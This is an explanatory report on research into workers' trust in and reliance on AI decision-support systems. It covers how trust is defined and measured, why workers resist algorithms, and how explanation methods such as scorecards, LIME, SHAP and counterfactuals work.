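# Explanations, pilots and co-design: do they make workers trust and use AI?

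## What trust in an AI system means and how it is measured

Hospitals, warehouses, factories and offices use artificial intelligence (AI) systems that recommend decisions, which employees then accept or reject. Many are black boxes, meaning that users see the inputs and outputs but not how the system gets from one to the other. Since the 1970s, engineers and psychologists have studied what makes people depend on machines, first with autopilots and plant controllers and more recently with AI. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from the older work.

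Suppose a system that reads vital signs and laboratory results recommends that a nurse on a night shift move one of her patients to closer observation. The screen shows no reason, the patient looks well to her, and only one monitored bed is free. Managers who want her to make good use of the system commonly try one of three approaches. They can have the system explain its outputs, for instance by listing the readings that raised the patient's risk score. They can introduce it in small, low-risk stages, perhaps starting with a month in which it runs in the background and nobody acts on its output. Or they can have nurses help design it, including what it predicts and when it interrupts them.

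Explanations, pilots and co-design may each make a nurse more willing to follow an AI system's recommendations. That is an improvement only if the recommendations are good, so it helps to have separate words for her attitude, her behaviour and the quality of the system.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Two definitions of trust dominate research on AI, and both predate today's systems. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust between people at work as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", expecting the other to do something important, whether or not anyone can monitor them. Lee and See (2004), writing about machines in *Trust in Automation*, defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automatic, will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something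 to lose.

The older definition describes trust as an intention, and the later one describes it as an attitude. In *Trust Us*, a paper that compares the two, a person forms an intention by weighing her attitude to the system against the risk she perceives. The nurse may think well of the system and still refuse to let it set a drug dose. For most purposes, it is enough to define trust by what the two definitions share, as an attitude of willingness to depend on a system when something is at stake.

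Trust requires having something at stake. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who does not trust a colleague but works smoothly with him because a powerful manager would punish him for any harm he did her. She can cooperate without taking a risk. Trust also requires more than predictability. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but people keep bad news from him because they know how he will react.

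Trustworthiness is the degree to which a system deserves to be relied on for a given task. Mayer and colleagues traced trustworthiness in people to ability, benevolence and integrity. They stressed that ability is specific to a domain, since a skilled analyst may be bad with customers. For machines, Lee and See replaced these three with performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why it was built). The proposed remedies match this list fairly well. Explanations give workers evidence about process, staged introduction about performance, and taking part in the design about purpose. Which remedy changes a worker's mind may therefore depend on what that worker doubted.

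Some philosophers question whether the word "trust" fits machines at all. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, cites Duran and Pozzi's distinction between trusting a thing and depending on it. People can depend on a thing simply because it has behaved regularly, while trust often involves expectations of goodwill and mutual obligation. Like most experimenters, Irlenbusch sets this dispute aside and asks whether people depend on AI systems to the degree that performance and safeguards justify.

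Reliance is the behaviour of following a system's advice or using its output. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. Lee and See point out that an operator who trusts a machine may still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, a nurse whose hospital requires her to follow the system's recommendation will do so even if she does not trust it. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) state in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect the decision. Usage figures from a workplace are therefore poor evidence of trust, especially where use is compulsory.

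Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Following it when it is wrong is overreliance. Lee and See give two examples of overreliance: pilots who trusted their autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. They also describe the opposite failure in paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. They attribute both failures to poor calibration, a mismatch between how much a person trusts the machine and what the machine can do. They add that trust can also be too coarse. A nurse with well-resolved trust notices when the system gets better or worse, and one with specific trust may depend on it for adults with infections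 but not for children.

Algorithm aversion, which can lead to underuse, means preferring a human judgement to an algorithm's even when the algorithm performs better. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey documented it in 2015 among people who had seen an algorithm err. Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore reported people who preferred the algorithm's judgement to a human one, and called this algorithm appreciation. Irlenbusch reads the later evidence as showing that neither is a fixed trait and that the same person may lean either way depending on the setting. The definition of aversion specifies that the algorithm performs better because a nurse who ignores a system that does worse than she does is showing good sense. Some refusals also rest on principle, such as a conviction that a person should make certain decisions.

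*Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences, found that the field confuses measuring trust, which is a state of mind, with measuring trustworthiness, the properties of a system that would justify that trust. For example, a vendor's report that 80% of users trust a product describes the users' attitudes but not whether the product deserves their trust.

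### Questionnaires

Most researchers measure trust with questionnaires. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use them. The most popular is the Trust between People and Automation scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Respondents rate twelve statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven of the statements express trust, for example "I am confident in the AI", and five express distrust. Other researchers use shorter questionnaires, such as the four statements in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), which include "I think I can trust the AI".

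Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension, so researchers often reverse the five distrust answers and average all twelve into a single score. Scharowski and colleagues tested whether this is justified. They had 1,485 US residents each watch two videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot, and then fill in the scale. In one video the system worked well, and in the other it failed, either because the car seemed not to slow for a pedestrian or because the chatbot said the sky was brown. A statistical model that treated trust and distrust as one dimension fitted the answers badly. A model with a separate score for each fitted clearly better, but still fell short on one common measure of fit.

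A single score that averages trust items with reverse-scored distrust items can hide mixed views. A nurse who admires the system's accuracy but suspects that management bought it to cut staff would score high on both trust and distrust. Her average would fall in the middle, close to that of a colleague who has no opinion. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of the measures in use, objects to reversed scoring for this reason.

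Trust scores from different studies may not measure the same thing. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) lists one instrument that divides trust in a chatbot into eight parts, including attachment and faith, and another that covers only confidence, reliability and an overall judgement. Scharowski and colleagues quote an estimate that more than half of publications reword the scale they borrow. Few researchers check whether the reworded version still works. In Scharowski and colleagues' own test, participants watched videos and had nothing to lose, although serious definitions of trust require that people have something at stake.

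### Measuring what people do with advice

Reliance is easier to observe. The crudest measures are the share of cases in which a person's decision agrees with the AI's and the share in which she changes her mind after seeing its advice. For numerical estimates there is a finer one, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A stock planner expects to sell 100 crates. The system forecasts 140, and she settles on 110. She moved 10 crates toward the advice out of a gap of 40, so the weight she gave the advice is 10/40, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it fully. A negative weight means she moved away from it. If the advice equals her first estimate, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

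The formula does not include the right answer. The planner's weight is 0.25 whether the firm goes on to sell 105 crates or 138, although she was right to give the forecast little weight in the first case and should have given it more in the second. A remedy that raises the weight of advice has raised reliance, but the measure does not show whether the increase was good.

Schemmer and colleagues measure appropriate reliance with two rates. A person first decides alone, then sees the AI's advice, then decides again. Among cases where the person is wrong at first and the AI is right, relative AI reliance is the share in which the person switches to the right answer. Among cases where the person is right at first and the AI is wrong, relative self-reliance is the share in which the person keeps the right answer. Perfectly appropriate reliance would put both rates at 1. Nobody expects to reach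 that, since some AI errors are random and leave no pattern for a person to detect.

Both rates leave out every case in which the worker and the AI agreed from the start. If the nurse had already decided to move the patient, her final decision reveals nothing about the effect of the recommendation. An older way of counting includes such cases and so credits people with good judgement for what may be coincidence. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found the field split, with ten using the older count and ten the newer. (The remaining two asked how far the technology dominates the person, for good or ill.)

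The newer count requires people to make a first decision without help, but in many jobs nobody does, because the recommendation is already on the screen when the case opens. Schoeffer and colleagues also warn that people may stick to a first answer once they have given it, so this method can change the behaviour being measured.

### When more reliance helps and when it harms

Comparing the two rates before and after a remedy shows how it affected decisions. Suppose a firm adds explanations to an AI system that advises its safety inspectors. Before the change, inspectors who were wrong when the AI was right switched to its answer 70% of the time, and inspectors who were right when the AI was wrong kept their own answer 40% of the time. Afterwards, the first rate is 90% and the second is 10%. The explanations have made inspectors more likely to follow the AI's advice, whether it is right or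 wrong.

If an inspector and an AI disagree in 50 cases, the AI might be right in 40 and the inspector in 10. An inspector who follows the AI more often might then decide correctly in 36 of the 40 cases instead of 28, but in only 1 of the 10 instead of 4. That is 8 more correct decisions in the first group and 3 fewer in the second, for a net gain of 5. If each side is right in 20 of 40 disagreements, the same change in behaviour gains 4 correct decisions and loses 6, for a net loss of 2.

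| Disagreements | Correct before | Correct after | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right in 40, inspector right in 10 | 28 + 4 = 32 | 36 + 1 = 37 | +5 |
| AI right in 20, inspector right in 20 | 14 + 8 = 22 | 18 + 2 = 20 | −2 |

The first rate rose by 0.20 and the second fell by 0.30, so in this example the explanations improve decisions overall only if the AI is right in more than three disagreements for every two in which the inspector is right. That ratio depends on the accuracy of both. Suppose that inspectors working alone get 70% of yes-or-no decisions right, and that their errors are independent of the AI's. If the AI is right 80% of the time, 100 inspections will on average include 24 disagreements in which the AI is right and 14 in which the inspector is right. The explanations then lead to 4.8 more correct decisions and 4.2 more errors, a small gain. If the AI is right only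 75% of the time, the disagreements number 22.5 and 17.5, and the explanations lead to 4.5 more correct decisions and 5.25 more errors. The extra trust in the AI then makes decisions slightly worse overall, even though the AI is still more accurate than the inspectors.

Accuracy alone can also mislead because people can reach the same accuracy by relying on a system in different ways. Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate this with a system that is right 70% of the time. People who follow half of its recommendations at random will get half their decisions right. If an intervention leads them to follow only 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct, their accuracy rises to 60%. It also rises to 60% if a different intervention leads them to follow 90% and the few they still reject are all correct. The first group has learned to pick out good advice, while the second has only become more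 willing to follow advice and would catch none of the system's mistakes.

### How to read the results of studies

The standardised mean difference (SMD), one of several standard ways to report an experiment's results, is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of the scores. Dividing by the spread lets readers compare results from a 7-point scale with results from a 100-point one. By a common convention, an SMD of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, an SMD of 0.5 means that the average person in the higher-scoring group scores above about 69% of the lower-scoring group, so the two groups still overlap heavily.

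Two experiments already described show how much effect sizes can differ. In the study by Scharowski and colleagues, viewers rated the risk at an average of 67 out of 100 in videos of failing systems and 24 in videos of working ones. The spread was about 33 points, so the SMD is roughly 1.3, which is very large. In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, average trust in the AI was 4.40 out of 7 among people who saw explanations and 4.45 among those who did not. The spread was nearly 1.2 points, so the SMD is about −0.04, which is close to zero. Yet the first reliance rate was 39% with explanations and 30% without, a difference that does not show up in the trust scores.

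A correlation, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities move together. Zero means no straight-line relation. In the video study, trust and distrust correlated at −0.70, so people who trusted more mostly distrusted less, with many exceptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between answers on a trust scale and how often people followed the AI's advice. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes along with the other. Here the square is 0.18, so stated trust accounts for under a fifth of the variation in how often people followed the advice, which makes it a weak stand-in for reliance. A correlation also doesn't show which came first, since people may come to report trusting a system after following it for a while.

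Any result from a sample is an estimate, and a confidence interval gives the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. The method for calculating a 95% interval would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants correctly overrode bad advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them. The paper reports this as an odds ratio, the odds of overriding with explanations divided by the odds without, where 1 means no difference. The ratio was 0.91, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 1.20. Because the interval includes 1, the experiment does not show that explanations affected overriding. It does not rule out an effect either, since the data would also fit a cut in the odds of nearly a third.

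An interval that excludes "no effect" can still be too wide to be very useful. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) provides a real example similar to that of the inspectors. Explanations that contained examples raised the first rate compared with explanations that pointed to features of the case, and lowered the second compared with no explanation. The 95% interval for the fall in the second rate ran from 1.0% to 24.6%. An employer could ignore a fall of 1.0%, but a fall of 24.6% might be a reason to switch the explanations off.

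Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, conducted a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate. They started with 1,305 search results, kept the 90 studies that met their statistical requirements, and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system is and how much people trust it. Combining studies reduces the effect of chance in small samples, but it doesn't correct weaknesses that the studies share. Of these 90 studies, 60 measured trust by survey or questionnaire, so the result reflects what people report feeling far more than what they do. An average can also hide opposite results in individual studies.

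The setting of a study matters as much as its statistics. In a laboratory experiment, now often run online, researchers set people a task and randomly assign who receives a remedy, such as explanations. In a field experiment, they do the same with people doing their ordinary work. Random assignment allows both kinds of experiment to show that the remedy caused the difference between groups. According to Irlenbusch, laboratory and online studies isolate a cause cleanly but their results may not hold elsewhere, while field studies capture behaviour in its natural setting but their results may reflect the particular organisation, task and staff.

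Nearly all the measurements described so far come from laboratory experiments. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, and that seven used a simulated AI. In a typical experiment, by Schemmer and colleagues, volunteers from a recruitment website judged whether hotel reviews were fake, for a fixed fee plus 12 cents per correct answer. The AI was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose test cases on which it was right exactly half the time, to have enough errors to study. This is a sensible way to measure the two rates, but the participants' overall accuracy then reflects a mix of cases that no user of the real system would meet. As the example of the inspectors shows, the mix can turn a gain into a loss. A field experiment has the real mix, but often no record of what the worker would have decided alone, and researchers cannot calculate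 either rate without it.

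## Why workers distrust AI systems, and how much of it comes from opacity

Proposals to explain AI systems, pilot them or design them with their users often start from the view that workers hold back because they cannot see how a system reaches its outputs. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) has published one version of this argument. In *Exploring Approaches to Keep an AI-Enabled Workplace Safe for Workers* (2024), Howard, then the institute's director, and Schulte wrote that users struggle to understand how black-box systems reach decisions, and that this "degrades trust in AI's operations and outcomes". They hoped explainable AI would help safety staff interpret, trust and manage such systems. The term covers methods that give people reasons for a model's outputs and models simple enough to read directly.

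The only source cited for the link between opacity and distrust is a 2023 survey by Gillespie and colleagues for the University of Queensland and KPMG Australia. A survey can show that wariness is common much more easily than it can show the cause. One way to test whether opacity is the cause is to look for distrust that rises or falls while the system stays equally opaque, and researchers have found a good deal of it.

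There is also evidence that opacity matters. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, describe research by Yeomans and colleagues on software that predicts which jokes a person will find funny. It finds other people who liked the same jokes, and its predictions are better than those of the person's friends and family. People distrusted it at first because a machine has no sense of humour, but became more willing to use it once they better understood why it worked. Sunstein and Gaffe conclude that people find it easier to see the reasons behind human advice. But lack of understanding is only one of twelve causes of aversion they list. They also warn that people who understand a system better may feel more entitled to overrule it, as happened in a field experiment at a fashion company.

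### Seeing the system make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 participants acted as university admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done, using information from their applications. A statistical model made the same predictions. The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group saw 15 of the model's forecasts next to the true results, another made 15 forecasts and saw how those turned out, a third did both, and the last did neither. All participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students, at $1 for each forecast that was close enough.

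The model outperformed people in all five studies. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's on the student task, and nearly twice as large on a second task, ranking US states by number of airline passengers. Among participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model outperform the human. Yet this group chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform.

Participants were more forgiving of themselves than of the model. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among those who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's forecasts. Average confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 among those who had seen no forecasts and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own results, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

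The participants who had seen the least of the model trusted it most, so opacity cannot explain the difference between these groups. All of them read the same short description of the model, which said that thoughtful analysts had built it from data on hundreds of past students.

Inflated expectations explain some of the drop. In the largest study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 correctly. It was therefore reasonable to lose some confidence in the model, but a mistake to turn to a forecaster who was even worse. Participants also believed that people learn from their errors better than models do, so they may have seen an error by the model as permanent.

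Among participants in the largest study who still thought the model more likely than themselves to make a perfect forecast, 55% bet on it after seeing it err, compared with 63% of those who had not seen it perform. The participants were students and online workers making an all-or-nothing choice, whereas a nurse can judge each recommendation separately. Dietvorst and colleagues did not vary how much people could see of the model's workings. They thought that transparency might make people more comfortable with the model, or might make it obvious that the model would err. Their result still suggests that a pilot may not build trust by itself, because workers in a pilot see the system make mistakes.

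### What people think the task requires

People are not generally averse to AI. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, combined 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants to work out when people prefer AI to humans. It sorts situations by whether people think the AI is more capable than a human and whether they think the decision has to take account of the individual.

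When people saw the AI as more capable than humans and thought personalisation unnecessary, they had a small preference for the AI (standardised mean difference 0.27, 95% interval 0.17 to 0.37). In all other cases, they had a medium preference for humans (−0.50, 95% interval −0.63 to −0.37).

A hospital might use one system to forecast how many beds it will need tomorrow and another to recommend care for a particular patient. Judging by these results, nurses would accept the bed forecast more readily, even if they understood neither system. Sunstein and Gaffe cite a similar finding by Castelo and colleagues, whose participants preferred humans for recommending romantic partners but algorithms for driving directions and weather forecasts, even though few people could explain how a weather forecast is made.

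Opacity may still contribute to distrust by affecting both beliefs. A nurse who cannot see what information a system uses may assume that it ignores what is unusual about her patient, and an explanation that lists his kidney disease among the inputs could change her mind. Her objection would be that the system treats patients as interchangeable, so an explanation would help only if the system does not do this.

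The meta-analysis also found that the preference for AI was stronger in what people said than in what they did, and stronger in countries with low unemployment. The unemployment result fits the idea that people resist AI when jobs are scarce, but it is only weak evidence because countries with low unemployment differ from others in many ways.

### Conflict with experience

Workers usually have their own view of a case before the system offers one. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion* (a different paper with the same main title), studied drivers on a large Asian ride-hailing platform that had begun to recommend where to find passengers. Drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation when it conflicted with their own past experience of that place at that time of day, or when other drivers were doing something else, even though the system was no less transparent in those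 cases.

The drivers may have been right to refuse the advice. Sunstein and Gaffe point out that the platform built the algorithm to make the whole system efficient, which may be bad for a particular driver. If the platform sends twenty drivers to a quiet district to shorten waits there, some of them may earn less than they would have at the airport. Sunstein and Gaffe still suspect some aversion, because better matching should raise drivers' total income and many of them would probably have gained by following the advice. But any particular driver might not have gained, so a refusal was not necessarily aversion.

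Workers may also have information that the system lacks. Sunstein and Gaffe describe a study by Allen and colleagues of corporate IT support staff, who resisted an algorithm's advice when they foresaw that following it would cause trouble elsewhere in the company's systems. Longer-serving staff believed that their experience let them take more into account.

One kind of opacity that does matter is not knowing which facts the system has already used. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, the editors' summary of a 39-paper issue of *Management Science*, describes three experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues. Participants predicted demand with an algorithm's help and sometimes had information it lacked. They tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights every time. As a result, they followed the algorithm too closely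 when their private information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't. Telling them which inputs the algorithm used reduced the problem by helping them judge when to depart from its advice.

### Overconfidence

Workers who think they are better than an AI system have no reason to defer to it, however well they understand it. Dargnies and colleagues (2024) compared the effect of this belief with that of opacity in an online hiring experiment, with 744 people acting as workers and 754 as managers. According to the special issue's editors, transparency had surprisingly little effect on whether people accepted the algorithm. Giving managers feedback on how well they had picked candidates told them nothing new about how the algorithm worked, but it raised the share who handed the decision to it from 34% to 50%.

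The workers in the experiment cared about fairness. When the algorithm ignored gender, 59% chose it over a human manager, compared with 47% when it did not. This preference is also a reaction to what the algorithm does, but workers can prefer it for that reason only if they know it ignores gender.

One of the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues supports the finding about managers. The researchers paid some participants for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, an easy target, and paid others under stricter rules. The easy target made participants less likely to choose the model. Those with the easy target were about as confident in the model as the others were, but more confident in themselves (3.20 out of 5, against 2.67).

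Workers' confidence in their own judgment is sometimes justified. Sunstein and Gaffe cite research on bail decisions in which an algorithm outperformed 90% of judges, but the top 10% outperformed the algorithm. Those top judges would do worse by deferring to it. A judge can't easily tell which group she is in. Seeing inside the algorithm would not help her find out, though a record of her past decisions and their outcomes might.

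### Control, blame and effort

Some people want to make a decision themselves even if they will make it less well. Sunstein and Gaffe cite experiments in which people gave up money to keep making a choice themselves. Employees also have reason to want control because they may have to answer for the result.

Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 US workers in healthcare, finance and management about AI systems they used at work. The six doctors kept the final decision and mostly wanted help checking the system's output. A radiologist wanted it to warn him when a scan was of poor quality or unlike the images in its training data. The five bank employees worked with software that approved or refused loans, and they had to tell customers the decision. One had seen two friends in very similar circumstances apply and only one get approved, and could not explain why.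 Others said the software gave them little means of taking into account bankruptcies caused by medical bills or natural disasters.

The bank employees complained loudly about opacity, but an explanation would have met only part of their complaint. They also wanted to tell customers what to change in order to qualify, and to correct decisions that had missed something important. Knowing how the software reached a refusal may not make an employee any happier if she has to defend it, thinks it is wrong and cannot change it.

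The third group worked under systems that assigned shifts and tasks or recommended what managers should do. A crew member at a restaurant chain compared the system to a new manager and said somebody visited every week to check that staff were obeying it. A recruiting director said that once the AI had recommended a candidate, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". Some workers wanted to know why the same colleague kept getting the best station, and an explanation of a single day's schedule would not tell them. Others missed talking to managers and colleagues now that the system did much of the coordination.

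Lee and colleagues conclude that workers' needs depended on who made the decision and who had to answer for it, and were not a general reaction to opacity. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common each complaint is, and the researchers chose the three fields because they expected them to differ. The interviews do show that the word "explanation" can cover several different demands. They also suggest why giving workers some control may meet needs that an explanation can't. A field experiment with vending-machine staff has tested this possibility.

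Workers also ignore AI systems because acting on their advice takes effort, which can look like distrust in usage figures. In a study of hotels by Garcia and colleagues, managers received price recommendations from an algorithm but could simply leave their prices as they were. They changed prices too rarely and lost revenue, even though they had useful knowledge that the algorithm lacked. Ben-David and colleagues found something similar among customers of an app that warned them when they were about to overdraw their bank accounts. The customers had no obvious reason to distrust the warnings, but many ignored them, and more responded when the messages were simpler. A longer explanation might have reduced the response further. Some clinicians likewise told Lee and colleagues that detail helps trainees but hinders experts.

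### Monitoring and fear of losing one's job

In most experiments, AI systems advise people about a task, but at work they may also assess them. *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) reports a field experiment on such assessment at a large financial services company, with 265 recently hired call-centre employees who phoned customers about overdue payments. Every day for a month, each employee received an email that reproduced the passages of their calls where they had made a mistake, highlighted each mistake and recommended what to say instead.

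An AI system wrote this feedback for about half the employees, and experienced managers wrote it for the rest. The company separately randomised what it told employees about the source, so about half of each group falsely believed their feedback came from the other source. This separates the effect of the feedback from the effect of its label. The table shows the average amount employees in each group collected per day, in local currency.

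| Actual source of feedback | Email named AI as the source | Email named a manager as the source |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 11,212 | 11,882 |
| Managers | 9,994 | 10,489 |

Employees who actually received AI feedback collected 12.9% more than those who received feedback from managers. The AI found more mistakes and suggested more corrections for each. But employees who believed their feedback came from AI collected 5.4% less than those who believed it came from a manager, regardless of its real source. Overall, employees who received AI feedback and knew it came from AI still collected about 7% more than those who received a manager's feedback and knew it came from a manager.

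Opacity is a poor explanation for the loss. Emails in both conditions had the same format and gave the same kind of reasons, down to the highlighted words. They differed in whether the top of the email said that the assessor was an anonymous manager or AI, and employees could not see how either had reached its judgements. In a later survey, employees who believed that AI had assessed them reported less trust in the quality of the feedback and more fear that AI would replace them. The rise in fear was clearer, at about 16 times its standard error (the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty), compared with about 2.4 times for the fall in trust. Tong and colleagues think that lower trust and greater fear both reduced performance, but they call this evidence suggestive because they did not randomise either.

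They treat the fear partly as a misperception, because the company was using the AI to train staff, not to replace them. But they also note that a quarter of call-centre operators were already considering replacing human agents with AI. A new employee on probation could reasonably worry about that, whatever her employer intends now. Explaining how the software detects mistakes would not reassure her, and a convincing explanation might worry her more.

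The loss appeared among employees who had been at the company for three months or less, and was not clearly present among those with four months or more. Tong and colleagues suggest that established staff have more support within the firm. But the subgroups were small, and nobody in the experiment had been with the company for more than seven months, so it provides little evidence about workers with years of service.

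Xu and colleagues tested a voice chatbot that worked as a logistics dispatcher in an experiment with more than 11,000 truck drivers. Drivers engaged with it less when it disclosed that it was a chatbot. Adding interjections and filler words to its speech reduced this effect, even though they didn't explain how the system worked.

### How much the tested remedies reduce aversion

If distrust has many causes, a remedy aimed at one of them should have a limited effect on average. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 89 effect sizes from 32 experimental studies of interventions against algorithm aversion. The average effect was 0.23, which is small. By comparison, giving managers feedback on their own hiring had an effect of about 0.37, using a standard conversion, in the experiment by Dargnies and colleagues.

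Capogrosso and colleagues divided the interventions into those aimed at the person, at the algorithm and at the setting in which the two interact. Changes to the setting worked best, with an average effect of 0.55. Their most promising examples include telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and presenting the task as more objective. Neither requires revealing how the algorithm works or depends on the algorithm being good.

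## How explanations are produced, and whether they describe what the model did

Opacity accounts for only part of workers' distrust, but explanations are the natural remedy for that part. An explanation helps a worker judge a recommendation only if it is faithful, meaning that it describes what the model computed. A list of sensible reasons that the model never used doesn't help a nurse decide when to overrule it.

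Some models are simple enough for their users to read directly. For the others, a second program usually produces a post-hoc explanation, made after the model has given its output. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) sorts explanations by the question a user might ask: why the model gave this output, what would have changed it, or which other cases are like this one. Haag found no significant difference in how much these types helped people do a task, but they differ greatly in how they work and how they can go wrong.

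### Models simple enough to read

Inventory software might forecast next week's sales as the average of the last four weeks' sales, a method known as a moving average. If the firm sold 90, 110, 100 and 140 crates, the forecast is 110. A stock planner can check this calculation. If she knows that 40 of last week's crates went to a one-off wedding order, she can work out that the order added 10 crates to the forecast and subtract them.

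A scorecard is nearly as easy to follow. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives one that estimates a released prisoner's risk of being arrested again within three years. People get one point for having at least two prior arrests and one for being 18 to 24 at release, and they lose one for being 40 or older. Two other items about the arrest record can each add a point. A score of 0 means a risk of 26.9%, 1 means 50.0%, and 2 means 73.1%. If neither of those other items applies, a 22-year-old with two prior arrests scores 2 and a 45-year-old with the same record scores 0. An algorithm chose the items and points from data, but a clerk could work out the score by hand.

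Generalised additive models are more flexible. They have a separate curve for each input and add up the heights of the curves to get the output. A maintenance planner could see from the temperature curve that the predicted risk stays flat up to 70 degrees and then climbs.

### Feature attribution

Many systems use models that nobody can read in this way, such as neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers. Feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it raised or lowered the output. The two best-known methods are LIME and SHAP.

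Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). Suppose a hospital's model gives a patient a high risk score. LIME makes many copies of the patient's record with small changes, such as a faster pulse or a lower temperature, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a weighted sum of the inputs to the resulting scores, counting the copies closest to the real patient most heavily. The nurse sees the inputs with the largest weights, usually as a bar chart. The weights describe the model's behaviour only for patients much like this one. They can also change from one run to the next, because LIME chooses the changes at random.

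SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. The players are the inputs. The payout, as *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) explains, is the difference between the prediction for this case and the average prediction. The share of input *i*, its Shapley value, is

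φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

*n* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group S of inputs that does not contain *i*, including the empty group. v(S) is the model's output when it has only the inputs in S, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The right-hand bracket is the change in the output when *i* joins the group. The left-hand bracket is the share of all possible orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before *i*. The result is the average change in the output from adding *i*, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs one at a time.

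Suppose a model warns a technician when a machine is likely to fail. The base risk is 10%. Vibration alone raises it to 30%, heat alone raises it to 20%, and the two together raise it to 60%. Vibration and heat can be added in two orders, so each order has a weight of one half.

| Order | Added by vibration | Added by heat |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration, then heat | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| Heat, then vibration | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
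| Average | 30 | 20 |

The technician would see a failure risk of 60%, made up of a base of 10%, 30 points for vibration and 20 points for heat. The two shares add up to the full rise of 50 points. LIME's weights are not guaranteed to add up this way. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the total has this property and two others they thought desirable.

Cooling the machine would lower the model's output from 60% to 30%, a drop of 30 points rather than the 20 the technician might expect from the Shapley value for heat. Bringing the vibration back to normal would lower the output by 40 points. The Shapley values differ from these drops because 20 points of the rise appear only when vibration and heat occur together, and the formula splits those 20 points evenly between them.

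The numbers also don't identify the cause of the failure. A worn bearing may be causing both the vibration and the heat. If the technician points a fan at the machine, the model's output will fall, but the bearing will still be worn. Rudin stresses that such explanations are about how a model works, not how the world works.

SHAP also has to take shortcuts, because 20 inputs form more than a million groups to evaluate. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) points out that the original method approximates the values by assuming, among other things, that the inputs vary independently. Heat and vibration tend to rise together, but under this assumption the software may evaluate machines that are shaking violently while cold. The model may have had no such machines in its training data, so its outputs for them may be meaningless.

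### Counterfactuals and similar cases

A counterfactual explanation directly answers the technician's question about cooling. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed them to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different one in future. The software changes the inputs a little at a time, reruns the model and looks for a small change that produces a different output. If the system issues a warning whenever the risk exceeds 40%, the technician might read that a normal temperature would not have triggered one. The bank employees interviewed by Lee and colleagues wanted something similar for refused customers.

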